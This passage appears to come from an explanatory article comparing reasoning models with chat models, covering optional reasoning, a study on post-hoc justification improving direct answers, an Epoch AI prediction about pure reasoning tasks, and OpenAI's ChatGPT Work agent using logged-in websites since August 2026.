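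Later designs avoided the first two objections by making reasoning optional. To replace a chat model, a reasoning model only has to match its speed, cost and quality when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Sol now fills both roles for ChatGPT's paying users, so reasoning models can be general replacements for chat models, even if long reasoning still isn't suited to every question.

Combining the two roles may still make direct answers worse, as GPT-5.6-terra's poor AIME score without reasoning suggests. But direct answers can also improve. Sin and colleagues found that training models to justify their answers afterwards made the answers more accurate in 91% of their tests, even though the models did no reasoning beforehand. As direct answers improve, reasoning adds less, so it is worth paying for on fewer questions.

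A 2025 article from Epoch AI made a broader claim about what kind of work reasoning models can learn. It predicted that they would become better than any human at "pure reasoning tasks", where the training text contains the relevant knowledge and a computer can easily check the answers, but argued that most economically valuable work is not of this kind. It gave the example of video editing, where an experienced person has to judge whether each cut is good enough, and reinforcement learning needs a great many such judgements. The article also expected reliable computer-using agents to arrive significantly later than good reasoning models.

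Such agents are now on sale. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has been able to use some websites that require a login, for example to book an appointment or sign up for a utility. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether these agents are reliable in the article's sense. The argument about feedback still applies to work like video editing, and it is a reason to expect little from extra reasoning there. But chat models also need examples or judgements of good work to learn from, so the argument doesn't justify keeping a separate chat model for such tasks.
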